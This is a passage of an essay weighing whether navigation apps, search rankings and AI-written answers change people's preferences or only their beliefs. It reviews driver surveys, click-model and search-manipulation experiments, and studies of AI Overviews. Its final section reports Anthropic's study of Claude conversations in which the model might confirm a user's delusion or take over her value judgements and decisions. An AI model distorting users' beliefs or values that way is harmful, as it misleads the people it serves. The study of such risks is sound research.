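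Guin and colleagues asked drivers how much time a recommended route would have to save before they switched to it. Fourteen per cent said that they always take the recommended route, 12 per cent wanted to save one or two minutes, 36 per cent three to five, 27 per cent six to ten, and 11 per cent more than that. The University of Florida's *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?*, a summary of the project, reduces these answers to a requirement of three to five minutes, which hides how much drivers differ. Drivers can have such thresholds without being fond of their own routes. The driver in the model has no such fondness, but near home she still requires a saving of four minutes because she trusts her own knowledge.

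The reasons people gave for ignoring the app are partly ambiguous in the same way. In Atlanta, 33 per cent said they did not trust the app's route, which is clearly a belief, and 8 per cent said the saving was too small. The most common answer, at 42 per cent, was that they preferred their typical route. That might be a taste, or it might depend on beliefs about the route. Payyanadan (2018) found that older drivers preferred familiar routes because they perceived them as shorter, more direct and less busy, so better information could have changed their preference.

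Such beliefs may well be false. The Conversation's *Recalculating by not driving the optimal route you're causing traffic jams* reports that only about a third of the routes in one set of recorded trips minimised travel time. Some drivers on the slower routes may have cared about something other than time, but many probably thought their route was the quickest. An app can therefore save time for people who did not know they were losing it.

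The drivers Samson and Sumi studied accepted recommendations when a trip was urgent. Otherwise many kept to roads they knew, and they left the app's route when it used unfamiliar streets, ignored local conditions, seemed unsuitable for driving or conflicted with their earlier experience. On the daily commute they mostly did not follow the recommended route, but they left the app running for the whole trip. Driving this way makes sense for someone who wants to know about traffic jams, but not for someone who wants the app to choose the route.

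Drivers are just as selective about official directions. Road Safety GB's *Drivers say ‘road ahead closed’ signs are ‘uninformative’* describes another RAC survey, in which only 30 per cent always followed the yellow diversion signs at road closures. Of those who didn't, 70 per cent relied on local knowledge to find a better way and 52 per cent followed their sat-nav. Drivers seem to choose between signs, sat-navs and their own knowledge according to which they think has the best information.

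The heaviest users include people with less knowledge of their own. Researchers at the University of East Anglia found that older drivers with a poorer sense of direction rely more on sat-nav, and that older drivers commonly use it for the entire journey to a new destination. In the model, a poor sense of direction means a larger v.

An experiment that changed drivers' beliefs would be better evidence than any of this. Ruiqi Ma and David Kaber came close to this in a 2007 experiment that Lee and colleagues describe. They gave people route information that was 100, 80 or 60 per cent accurate, and trust in the information fell more steeply than its accuracy. Trusting information is not the same as following it, but Lee and colleagues expected drivers to stop using a system whose accuracy was not kept high. Errors should matter less to someone who follows directions because they enjoy being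 guided.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Lee and colleagues expected compliance to be lower on short trips, where drivers know the roads, but it was 75 to 79 per cent on trips under 10 kilometres and 65 to 70 per cent on longer ones. They attribute this to commuters from satellite cities, who have to deal with awkward access roads and the bridges over the Han River. Compliance may also be lower on longer trips because drivers have more chances to deviate, even if they trust the app just as much. A driver who accepts each of the app's decisions 95 per cent of the time would follow the whole proposed route on 77 per cent of trips with five decisions, but on only 60 per cent of trips with ten.

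The places where Seoul drivers deviated support the local-knowledge account better. On weekdays, they left the proposed route most often per kilometre near the start of the trip, typically to join the main road at a different point. At weekends, they deviated most near the destination, where many were visiting for leisure and missed an exit or went to the wrong place.

In the Amsterdam trial, Wilmink and colleagues found no relationship in the logs between compliance and incidents or bad weather, even though 30 per cent of questionnaire respondents said they used the app in such conditions. This result is harder to explain, because an accident on the usual road ought to raise the expected saving. Perhaps drivers also trust the app less when traffic is changing quickly, but the trial provides no way to check this.

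The difference between new and familiar trips doesn't by itself rule out a change of taste, because people who had stopped enjoying finding their way, or found it more of an effort, would notice this mainly in new places. But neither change accounts well for the 46 per cent of Atlanta drivers who use an app to get to work. They already know the way, so they have little effort to save and no puzzle to enjoy, but they can't know about that morning's traffic. Some will have started the app out of habit. Nor would a change of taste by itself explain why people want to save a certain number of minutes before they switch routes, or why they overrule a route that conflicts with what they know. The belief that the app's route is better explains all of this without a change of taste.

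For the same reason, changes in traffic are weak evidence that tastes have changed. Metz, in *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, describes emerging evidence that digital navigation diverts local trips onto major roads with new capacity and increases the use of minor ones. Drivers who had always wanted to save time would produce both effects once they learned where they could.

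### Truck drivers

Professional drivers can check a navigation system's directions against more knowledge of their own, and they have more to lose if either is wrong. Wilmink and colleagues report a field test by Arentze and colleagues in which 100 truck drivers tried a new navigation system. The system considered which roads trucks can use comfortably and safely, as well as harms such as sending trucks through built-up areas. It first only tracked the drivers and later gave them directions, so Arentze's team could compare the two periods.

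The drivers followed the directions enough to move from smaller roads to larger ones, which improved travel distance and time. But they often left the proposed route, on average 2.55 times a day. Their main reasons were travel time and whether a truck could get through, which any haulier would have considered before sat-nav existed. The test doesn't show whether they were right to leave the route.

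TaxiPoint similarly argues that taxi drivers, who work the same streets every day, can spot congestion and restrictions that an automated system may miss. That is plausible, but the RAC's figures are for UK drivers in general and don't show how often taxi drivers overrule the app or how well their choices turn out.

### When the app ranks routes by something other than time

In most of these cases the driver and the app wanted the same thing, an early arrival. With eco-routing, an app ranks routes by fuel use instead of time, so its goal can differ from the driver's. Suppose the greener route takes three minutes longer and three drivers take it. The first has always cared about fuel. The second assumes that the route at the top of the screen is the quickest. The third used to care only about time but has come to care about fuel after months of seeing the figures. If the app displays the extra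 three minutes prominently, the second driver will switch back to the faster route, and the other two will not. To tell those two apart, a researcher would need to have asked them, before they used the app, how many minutes they would give up to save a litre of fuel.

People may choose a different route on a navigation screen without their preferences having changed. Samson and Sumi describe a web survey by Pfleging and colleagues in which respondents most often considered whether a route was the fastest. But when they had to choose a route home from work on a mock-up navigation screen, 49.1 per cent picked the fuel-efficient one, 18.4 per cent the fastest and 3.5 per cent the shortest. The screen may have made them care more about fuel, or they may always have cared and it offered them an option that drivers can hardly identify for themselves. The choice was also hypothetical, so they lost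 no time by picking the fuel-efficient route.

Superroute, which was used in real cars, did not always recommend the fastest route. It aimed to spread traffic over the network, and its designers accepted up to three minutes of extra travel time for some users. Participants followed its advice on about half of the evaluated trips, but Wilmink and colleagues do not report whether they followed the slower routes less often than the fast ones. A small laboratory experiment by Djavadian and colleagues, which Wilmink and colleagues cite, gives more detail about who complies. Twenty-five people chose routes in a virtual road network, and they were willing to take one that helped other drivers as long as it was not much slower than their own. Their compliance depended on how altruistic they were and how well they knew their usual route, and it was higher when they were well informed and well rewarded.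 They seem to have been applying standards they already had.

A driver can also follow a route chosen by a criterion she doesn't know about. The Seoul service ranked routes by a "virtual cost" that multiplied travel time by a factor for the type of road and then added other weights. In Lee and colleagues' example, each second on a local road counts as 1.55 and each second in a tunnel as 1.4. Leaving the other weights aside, 110 seconds in the tunnel would count as 154 and 100 seconds on local roads as 155, so the software would propose the slower route. A driver who took it because she believed it was the fastest would arrive ten seconds later, but her preference for the fastest route would not have changed.

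## How the order of search results steers clicks and opinions

The driver in Seoul doesn't know what her navigation service counts as a good route, and search engine users similarly see an ordered list of results without the scores that produced it. Search is easier to study than driving because researchers can move a result up or down the page without changing its text. If clicks then change, the position must be the cause. Researchers can use the same method to test whether the order of results affects what people believe and how they intend to vote.

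### Why order matters even if tastes stay the same

The simplest explanation of position effects is the cascade model, which Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, describe and extend. A searcher reads from the top, decides about each result in turn, clicks the first one that looks good enough and then stops. If result i looks good enough to her with probability rᵢ, the probability that she clicks it is

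P(click on i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

The terms after rᵢ give the probability that she rejected everything above it. Suppose page A looks good enough to 60 per cent of searchers, page B to 50 per cent and page C to 40 per cent.

| Page | Looks good enough to | Clicks when the order is A, B, C | Clicks when the order is C, B, A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18% |
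| B | 50% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% |
| C | 40% | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8% | 40% |
| None | | 12% | 12% |

Page A loses more than two thirds of its clicks when it moves to the bottom of the list, although searchers think no less of it. They apply the same standards to both lists, but they stop early because reading on takes effort and they have already found a good enough result.

The example also shows how badly revealed preference, or inferring preferences from choices, can mislead. Someone who saw only the clicks on the first list would conclude that A was seven and a half times as popular as C, while the clicks on the second list would suggest that C was more than twice as popular as A.

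Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four explanations of how a result's position affects clicks by altering the ranking of a major search engine and recording what people clicked. The cascade model best explained position effects near the top of the page. The data did not fit well with models in which some people click the top result indiscriminately, or in which attention simply fades from one rank to the next. This is some evidence against Harari's picture of people who take the top result as the truth, since clicking it indiscriminately would be the most complete form of deference. Some people may still click this way, but that doesn't seem to explain the general pattern.

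The basic model is too simple because it allows only one click and assumes that searchers never give up. Chapelle and Zhang let searchers return to the results after a disappointing page, or quit. When they fitted this version to 58 million UK search sessions, it predicted clicks best if a searcher who hadn't yet found what she wanted had a 90 per cent chance of going on to the next result. Because these chances multiply, she would reach the tenth result only 39 per cent of the time if none of the earlier results satisfied her.

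### When the better result is in second place

Effort may not be the only reason people click high on the page. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) concluded from an eye-tracking experiment that students trusted Google's ranking enough to click higher results even when the descriptions of lower results looked more relevant. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. The researchers asked 22 students to answer ten questions, for example by finding the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan. Some students saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order, but none suspected any manipulation.

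Other people then judged how relevant each description looked, without knowing where Google had ranked it. The clearest evidence comes from cases in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results. Across the normal and swapped conditions combined, students chose the upper result in 34 of 36 cases when the judges thought it was better, in 20 of 24 when the judges thought the two were equally good, and in 15 of 24 even when the judges thought the lower one was better.

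Students did respond to relevance, but position often outweighed it. Joachims and colleagues attributed this to trust in Google, since students looked at the top two descriptions about equally often. Their eye-tracking data are also consistent with another explanation. In an earlier phase of the study, with the normal ranking, students had looked at the second description before only 57 per cent of their clicks on the top result. In the other 43 per cent they hadn't compared the two, which the cascade model predicts without any special trust in Google.

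Trust can also be a good reason to click a result that looks worse. Suppose a student knows from experience that the top result beats the second four times out of five, odds of 4 to 1. She reads both descriptions and the second looks better. If that impression is twice as likely when the second result is better as when the top one is, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and she should still click the top one. In the swapped condition this would often be a mistake, because the researchers had weakened the connection between rank and relevance without telling her. Her mistake would come from a false belief about the list, not from her taste in web pages.

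Students did notice something was wrong when the whole page of results was reversed. They read more descriptions, and the average position of the results they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. The basic cascade model can't explain that drop, since reversing the list in that model leaves the total number of clicks unchanged, as the table above shows. Some students presumably gave up or tried another query. Pan and colleagues report that students who faced the worse rankings did worse despite looking harder. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that when they put the right answer low on the first page, people searched for longer and found it less often.

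About ten years later, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Hamburg. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* reports that position again strongly affected where students looked, but that relevance now mattered much more for what they clicked. Google's top result received about 80 per cent of first clicks in its normal place, about 55 per cent in second place and about half at the bottom of the page. Students who saw the reversed list spent an average of 38 seconds on the results page, compared with 17 for those who saw the normal list.

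The German students may have been less trusting, but most were studying library and information science or a related field, so they were probably better than average at judging sources. They also did the relevance ratings themselves, after clicking, and may have rated the results they had chosen too generously. They couldn't type their own queries, either. With samples this small, the two experiments are compatible with either a real change in behaviour over ten years or no change.

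### Moving results on people's own searches

All these students knew they were in a laboratory. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) studied ordinary searches, using a browser extension that rearranged results before the page appeared. This delayed the page by about 40 milliseconds, too little to notice. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or changed it, for instance by swapping two results. Eighty-five people used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024, and the team analysed 45,625 of their clicks.

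On Google, the top result had a click rate of 43 per cent in its normal place. Moving it down one place lowered the rate to 24 per cent, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. Moving the second result down to third reduced its clicks by 39 per cent. The effect looked even larger on Bing, but participants made only about 600 searches there. The researchers knew the participants or had contacted them directly, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone.

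Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that clicks would not depend on the arrangement of results if stable preferences alone determined them. This is true only if "preferences" means a complete ranking of the available pages, which searchers lack because they don't know what most of the pages contain. The searchers in the cascade example had stable tastes, but order still affected their clicks by affecting which pages they considered. The researchers mention limited attention and trust in the search engine as possible causes, neither of which involves a new taste.

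The cascade model accounts for most of the effect, but perhaps not all of it. Under the model, a result that attracts 43 per cent of searchers in first place would fall to 24 per cent in second place if the result now above it attracted 44 per cent. But other results did worse than Google's original top result when the extension put them first, so the replacement must have attracted somewhat less than 44 per cent. The model therefore predicts a slightly smaller fall than the one observed. The gap is small, and these figures are averages over very different kinds of search, but trust in the ranking could explain some of it.

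Other features of the page also affect clicks. On searches that brought up a box of shopping offers, which accounted for about 3 per cent of clicks, the team compared the ordinary page with one that had no box or advertisements. Adding both back and moving the top result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66 per cent. Google can therefore redirect a lot of traffic away from a business without persuading anybody that the business is worse. The European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service, which concerned this kind of power, prompted the experiment.

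### What clicks reveal about preferences

Search engines use clicks to adjust their rankings, so a result's position can affect its later ranking. In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the first result received the most clicks. An engine that ranked results by clicks would therefore reinforce its existing ranking, whatever it was. This resembles Heckman's urns in which everyone who draws a red ball adds more red ones. A page that gets a lucky start could stay on top without any change in searchers' tastes.

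Joachims and colleagues suggested a better way to infer preferences from clicks. If someone skips the top two results and clicks the third, we can infer that she thought the third looked better than the two she skipped. A click on the top result doesn't show that she preferred it to the others, since she may not have looked at them. Preferences inferred this way agreed with human judges about 81 per cent of the time, not far below the judges' 90 per cent agreement with each other.

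### What people open and what they buy

Clicking on a result doesn't commit anyone to it, so it would be more worrying if rankings also made people want the top results. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, investigated this with data from the travel site Expedia. Expedia normally puts the hotels it expects people to like near the top, which makes it hard to tell whether they sell well because of their position or because they are good. But for some searches, it listed hotels in random order. Greminger (2022), who later used the same data, estimates that this happened in about 30 per cent of sessions and analysed 51,510 of them. After removing errors, such as rooms priced at more than $19 million a night, Ursu kept about four and a half million of the almost ten million observations in the full data set.

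She found that a hotel's position affected whether people opened its page, but not whether they booked once they had opened it. Suppose 100 people open a hotel's page when it is at the top of the list and 40 open it when it is tenth, and one in twenty of those who open it makes a booking. The hotel gets five bookings from the top and two from tenth place, even though the people who looked at it liked it equally well in both positions.

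Ursu concluded that a high rank makes a hotel easier to find but doesn't change what people expect from it or how much they value it. She estimated that each position was worth $1.92 to consumers on average, less than earlier studies had found without random rankings. People who scroll down to the tenth hotel may be keener to book than those who open the first one they see, which could hide a small direct effect of rank on booking. Even so, Ursu's results are good evidence against the idea that people simply come to want whatever the site puts first.

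Hotel shoppers can check the price, photographs and location for themselves, but people looking for facts often have no evidence beyond the pages they open. If the list of results determines what they read, it can also affect what they conclude.

### Can the order of results change votes?

*The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments on whether the order of search results changes voting preferences, with a total of 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American experiments used Australia's 2010 election, about which participants knew little. They read short descriptions of the two main candidates, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes doing research on a mock search engine. Everybody had access to the same web pages, but some participants saw pages favouring one candidate first, others saw pages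 favouring the opponent first, and a control group saw a balanced order. Participants then stated their preferences again. The Indian experiment took place during that country's 2014 general election, with participants who were voters in it.

Their best-known claim, which *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) repeats, is that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided people by at least 20 per cent. This is the relative increase in the number of people in the biased groups who supported the favoured candidate. If 50 out of 100 people supported her before the search and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20 per cent, but the net change is only 10 people in 100. Bonart and Schaer (2018), in *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results*, note that the paper has also drawn criticism for exaggerating its effects.

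The effect has held up in later experiments, though many were by the same researchers. In *Suppressing the search engine manipulation effect* (2017), Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues reported three more experiments, with 3,600 participants in 39 countries. The shift was 39.0 per cent, compared with 37.1 per cent in the original experiment with the same design. A later replication by Epstein's group, with more than 1,000 US residents, found that biased results also changed opinions on topics such as fracking and the dangers of artificial intelligence.

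*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) developed a measure of how strongly a list of results leans to one side, and tested it by having people state an opinion, look at up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, and state their opinion again. The bias of the list predicted how far people's opinions moved, but only among those who clicked on articles. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more open to persuasion. Still, the result suggests that seeing one side at the top of a list does little by itself to change opinions, and that most of the persuasion happens when people read the articles.

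### A new voting intention without new values

A voting intention is usually a derived preference. Suppose a voter wants to keep her local hospital open and cares about nothing else in the election. She thinks candidate X has a 55 per cent chance of keeping it open and candidate Y a 45 per cent chance, so she supports X. After reading several articles praising Y, she raises her estimate for Y to 60 per cent, lowers her estimate for X to 50, and switches to Y. The search engine may have misled her about the candidates, but she still wants to keep the hospital open.

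The articles could also have changed the standard by which she judges the candidates, by persuading her that low taxes matter more than the hospital. The information test described earlier could distinguish this from a change in her beliefs, since correcting the facts should bring her back to X only if her beliefs were responsible. Epstein and Robertson asked their participants how much they liked and trusted each candidate, and those answers could change for either reason.

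The 2017 experiments included something close to the information test. When the researchers displayed a warning that the ranking was biased, the shift fell from 39.0 to 22.1 per cent, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8 per cent. People who saw a warning also spent more time on lower results. This fits a change of belief well. Someone who thinks a list is neutral will take a run of articles favouring one candidate as a sign that the evidence favours that candidate, and will discount them if she learns that the ranking is biased. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* cites earlier research which found that most users think search engines are neutral.

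The warnings didn't remove the effect completely, but this isn't a sign that tastes had changed, because a voter who is warned that the list leans to one side still doesn't know what the articles lower down contain. Only a list that alternated between the two candidates eliminated the shift. Because the warnings appeared while people were searching, they show that a correct belief about the list can prevent much of the change in opinion, but not whether it would reverse an opinion already formed.

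If changes of belief explain the effect, people who already know a lot about a subject or feel strongly about it should change their opinions less, because a few more articles add little to what they already know or think. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that prominent viewpoints mainly affect people without strong prior opinions, often without their noticing. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) studied people with strong opinions. Those who saw biased results read more material that contradicted their views, but they interacted less with the page and 19 per cent abandoned the search, probably because the results put them off.

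Unlike participants in the original American experiments, most voters in real elections have heard of the candidates, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and the campaigns. Epstein and Robertson's participants stated their preferences immediately after a single search, so nobody knows whether the shift would have lasted until a polling day weeks later. A small effect could still decide a close election, especially if a dominant search engine favoured the same candidate on every search.

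### Searching to check whether a story is true

Searching can mislead people even if nobody has manipulated the results. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge recent news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Searching made them more likely to believe the false articles. In the first of five experiments, people encouraged to search were about 19 per cent more likely to believe a false article than those who weren't.

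The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. When a false story is new, reliable sources may not have covered it yet, and most of the pages a search engine can find repeat it. Some participants made this worse by searching for the article's own headline or web address, which tends to bring up copies of the same claim. The experiments compared searching with not searching, so they don't separate the effect of the order of results from the effect of a lack of better pages.

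These people searched because they wanted an accurate answer, and they ended up further from the truth. Harari's remark about top results defining "truth" describes them fairly well, as long as we take it as a claim about their beliefs rather than their desires.

Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied how people's own queries contribute to the problem. *The narrow search effect* reports 21 studies, with almost 10,000 participants, in which people tended to choose search terms that reflected what they already believed about subjects such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her may search for the dangers of caffeine, and a search engine that follows her wording closely will return pages about the dangers. She then has little reason to change her mind, although a search for the benefits would have found plenty.

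Encouraging people to correct for their narrow queries themselves had only a limited effect. They revised their beliefs more when the search tool returned broader results for the same narrow query. It follows that many of them hadn't realised how much their wording narrowed the results, rather than being determined to hear only what they agreed with.

### How much people choose for themselves

*Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023) is a later study led by Ronald Robertson, Epstein's co-author on the manipulation experiments. Robertson and colleagues used a browser extension to record more than 300,000 pages of results that participants saw, and the links they followed, around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. In both years, the news sources that people chose to visit were less reliable than those Google had listed for them, and more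 partisan in the direction of their own politics.

People seem to have picked the sources that suited them, since their choices should have looked more like the list if the ranking had determined them. British drivers similarly overrule their sat-navs when they think they know a better road. Position still matters, because a partisan source would presumably get even more visits from the top of the page. It's also unclear where the partisanship came from, because people who had spent years reading one side's news, some of it found through Google, might make the same choices as people who had always leaned that way.

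But the study does show that people's own preferences are often strong enough to override the ranking. By the rule that Joachims and colleagues proposed, a reader who skips two mainstream newspapers to open a partisan site in third place reveals something about her preferences. A reader who opens the newspaper at the top may prefer it, or she may just have stopped at the first acceptable result.

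## When search gives an answer instead of a list

When a search engine returns a list, the searcher usually has to open a page to find out what it contains. AI-written answers can spare her that step. Google's AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, are summaries that appear at the top of many results pages, with links to a few sources. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude may not show a list at all. In both cases, the software combines the sources into an answer, and the user no longer compares them herself.

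A reader who gets one answer instead of a list saves time, but she can miss a disagreement between sources. Suppose two web pages each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. In 32 per cent of cases one is right and the other wrong (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a reader who opens both sees that they disagree and knows she should look further. A summary that gives only one of the two answers hides the disagreement. It may well be right more often than she would have been, but when it is wrong she has no reason to suspect it.

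People can also ask a chatbot questions that a list of pages answers badly. A search for "should I leave my job" brings up articles written for a general audience, while a chatbot will discuss the user's own job and may tell her what she ought to want from it.

### Clicks with and without a summary

Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 58 per cent made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. In a later abstract, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) counted 91,121 visits to Google results pages and found that about 18 per cent of searches produced a summary. People clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without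 one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1 per cent of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of pages with a summary and 16 per cent of pages without one, though a session counted as ended if they left the browser for at least five seconds.

Overviews appear more often for long queries and questions, which a couple of sentences may be enough to answer anyway. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of queries and for differences between people, but they say their data cannot establish cause. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some pages will have differed from what people saw.

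An experiment the following winter tested whether Overviews affect how often people click through to other websites. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. The table gives the average number of clicks to outside websites per search, excluding advertisements.

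| Type of search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The top row shows the effect of the Overview itself, a fall of 38 per cent. Pew could compare only the two kinds of search in the first column, and here that comparison gives almost the same result. Without an Overview, the searches that trigger one would apparently have led to nearly as many clicks as other searches. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revised the fall to 39.8 per cent and reported that links inside the Overviews accounted for only about 8 per cent of all clicks.

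The effect came from searches where the Overview was at the very top of the page. This fits what is known about the effect of position, though the searches where Google places Overviews lower may involve different kinds of question. Hiding the Overviews raised clicks by about 0.28 per search among people who said they were comfortable using AI tools, compared with 0.15 among everyone else.

Most of the people whose Overviews disappeared had presumably grown used to getting answers without clicking, since Google had been showing Overviews for well over a year. Yet they clicked almost as often on the searches where Overviews had been removed as on others, and over 95 per cent either noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. Their clicks came back within two weeks, which suggests that the summaries hadn't destroyed their taste for reading sources or their ability to use them. The experiment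 could have missed a smaller lasting change, because it had no comparison group of people who had never seen an Overview.

Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that Overviews bring users no measurable benefit. But people might not notice savings of a few seconds. Trust in AI-generated information did not differ between the groups either.

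A third group had every search redirected to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. Many of its members uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed gave ratings of about 3. They clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group over all searches. The dropouts make the click figures unreliable, but many of them went to some trouble to get the old page back, which is some evidence against Harari's suggestion that people's wants will form around whatever the tool offers.

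A newspaper's experiment gives a more favourable picture of AI answers. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's website in October and early November 2024. All of them searched the same archive, but some also saw, above the usual results, an AI answer citing up to five articles. These readers opened 18 per cent fewer articles per search but searched 29 per cent more often, so they opened 6 per cent more overall. The share of searches that led to a cited article rose by 14 percentage points, far more than the 1 per cent in Pew's data. People who visit a newspaper's website presumably want to read articles, whereas many people who ask Google a question only want the answer.

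Lee, Lee and colleagues also report that AI answers exposed readers to a wider range of topics, equivalent to about five and a half equally read topics per person instead of four and a half. But they counted an answer as consumed once the page displayed it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the answers people read. They also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited. When they counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics for individual readers did not differ significantly.

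### When people check the answer

Leaving the sources unopened can be sensible. If an answer is right with probability p, an error would cost the user L, and a check that catches any error costs c, she should check only when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose p is 95 per cent and checking takes 2 units of effort. If she wants the release date of a film and a mistake would do her 5 units of harm, checking prevents only 0.25 units of harm on average, so she shouldn't check. If she wants the dose of a medicine and a mistake would do her 1,000 units of harm, checking prevents 50 on average, so she should. But if she wrongly believes that the answers are right 99.9 per cent of the time, she will estimate the benefit at 1 unit and skip the check, even though she cares about her health.

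People seem to check references rarely. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time on every system. ChatGPT's users did so most, hovering about 22 per cent of the time and clicking about 12 per cent. Even so, satisfaction was mostly above 4, and the pattern held for systems whose references were less accurate. This is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort, since people should check more when the references are worse. They probably couldn't tell that the references were worse without opening them.

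Some of these answers concern subjects where errors can cause harm. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues, who found AI Overviews on 84 per cent of results pages about baby care and pregnancy. The Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

Making answers easier to check does not always help people judge them accurately. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to help people judge whether an AI answer was true: the full document, a few passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model. Overall, the passages and the explanation both made people more efficient without making them less accurate. But when the answer was a list or summary, which a reader can't confirm by finding one sentence, people were slightly less accurate with either aid than with the full document. They also relied more on these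 answers when they had the AI explanation.

Participants trusted the explanation no more than the document or the passages, but those who saw it seemed to put more trust in the AI that had written the answers. One interpretation in the study is that they accepted more answers and inferred from this that the AI must be accurate. If so, they came to trust the AI more without any new evidence that its answers were right.

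People also differ a good deal in how much they rely on a chatbot's answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tracked the sources people consulted after a chatbot had answered them, and found that relying too much and relying too little were both partly personal tendencies. It could not identify what caused these tendencies.

### From routes to destinations

Harari argues by analogy from Google Maps to authority over people's lives. In his view, if people let an app choose their route because it does better on average, they will let AI decide about work, health and love once its advice does better there too, and in the end AI will choose their goals.

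The evidence on drivers supports the first part of this fairly well, although many drivers overrule the app when they think they know better. The evidence is harder to apply to the last part, because users tell a route planner where they want to go, while an adviser can suggest the destination.

"Better on average" is clear only once someone has said what counts as better. The driver who wants to arrive early can compare the app's times with her own and stop using it if it does worse. Suppose instead that a chatbot persuades a musician to care more about money, and she moves into banking. Her satisfaction with the move can't show that the chatbot chose better than she would have, because the chatbot helped set the standard she uses to judge the move.

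However, the line between means and ends is not sharp. A patient might ask for the quickest way to the hospital, then which hospital is best for a hip operation, then whether to have the operation, and finally whether she should mind giving up skiing. Only the last question is clearly about what to value. A patient asking whether to have the operation may already have firm views about pain and risk and want to know what follows from them. Much advice about "goals" is like this, and following it would change only a derived preference.

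The analogy could still hold if users misplace their trust. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable about recipes and tax forms may conclude that it is also reliable about marriage. Drivers' trust in navigation apps gives little support for this, because drivers quickly learn whether a route was good, while people seldom get such quick feedback on a decision to marry.

### A million and a half conversations

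Better evidence would come from what people ask chatbots to decide. In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. By this definition, neither deference nor loss of skill is disempowering in itself. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has gained access to GPS.

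Nobody can tell a person's true values from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model discarded conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as coding help, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe case involving beliefs might be one in which Claude confirmed a delusion. For value judgements, it might be one in which the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and for actions, one in which she handed over many decisions in different parts of her life. In the table, the rates of potential distortion come from the summary on Anthropic's website, and the last column comes from the paper.

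| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Conversations with signs that it happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

These rates are rough. The grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but there were only four levels, so a moderate case could still be graded as severe. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. In the paper, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

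People do ask chatbots about ends, mostly on their own initiative. Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push these users, who asked questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answers. In about 1 in 3,900 conversations, a user treated Claude as a master or a divine being, or submitted to it completely. These severe cases are the closest to Harari's idea of authority.

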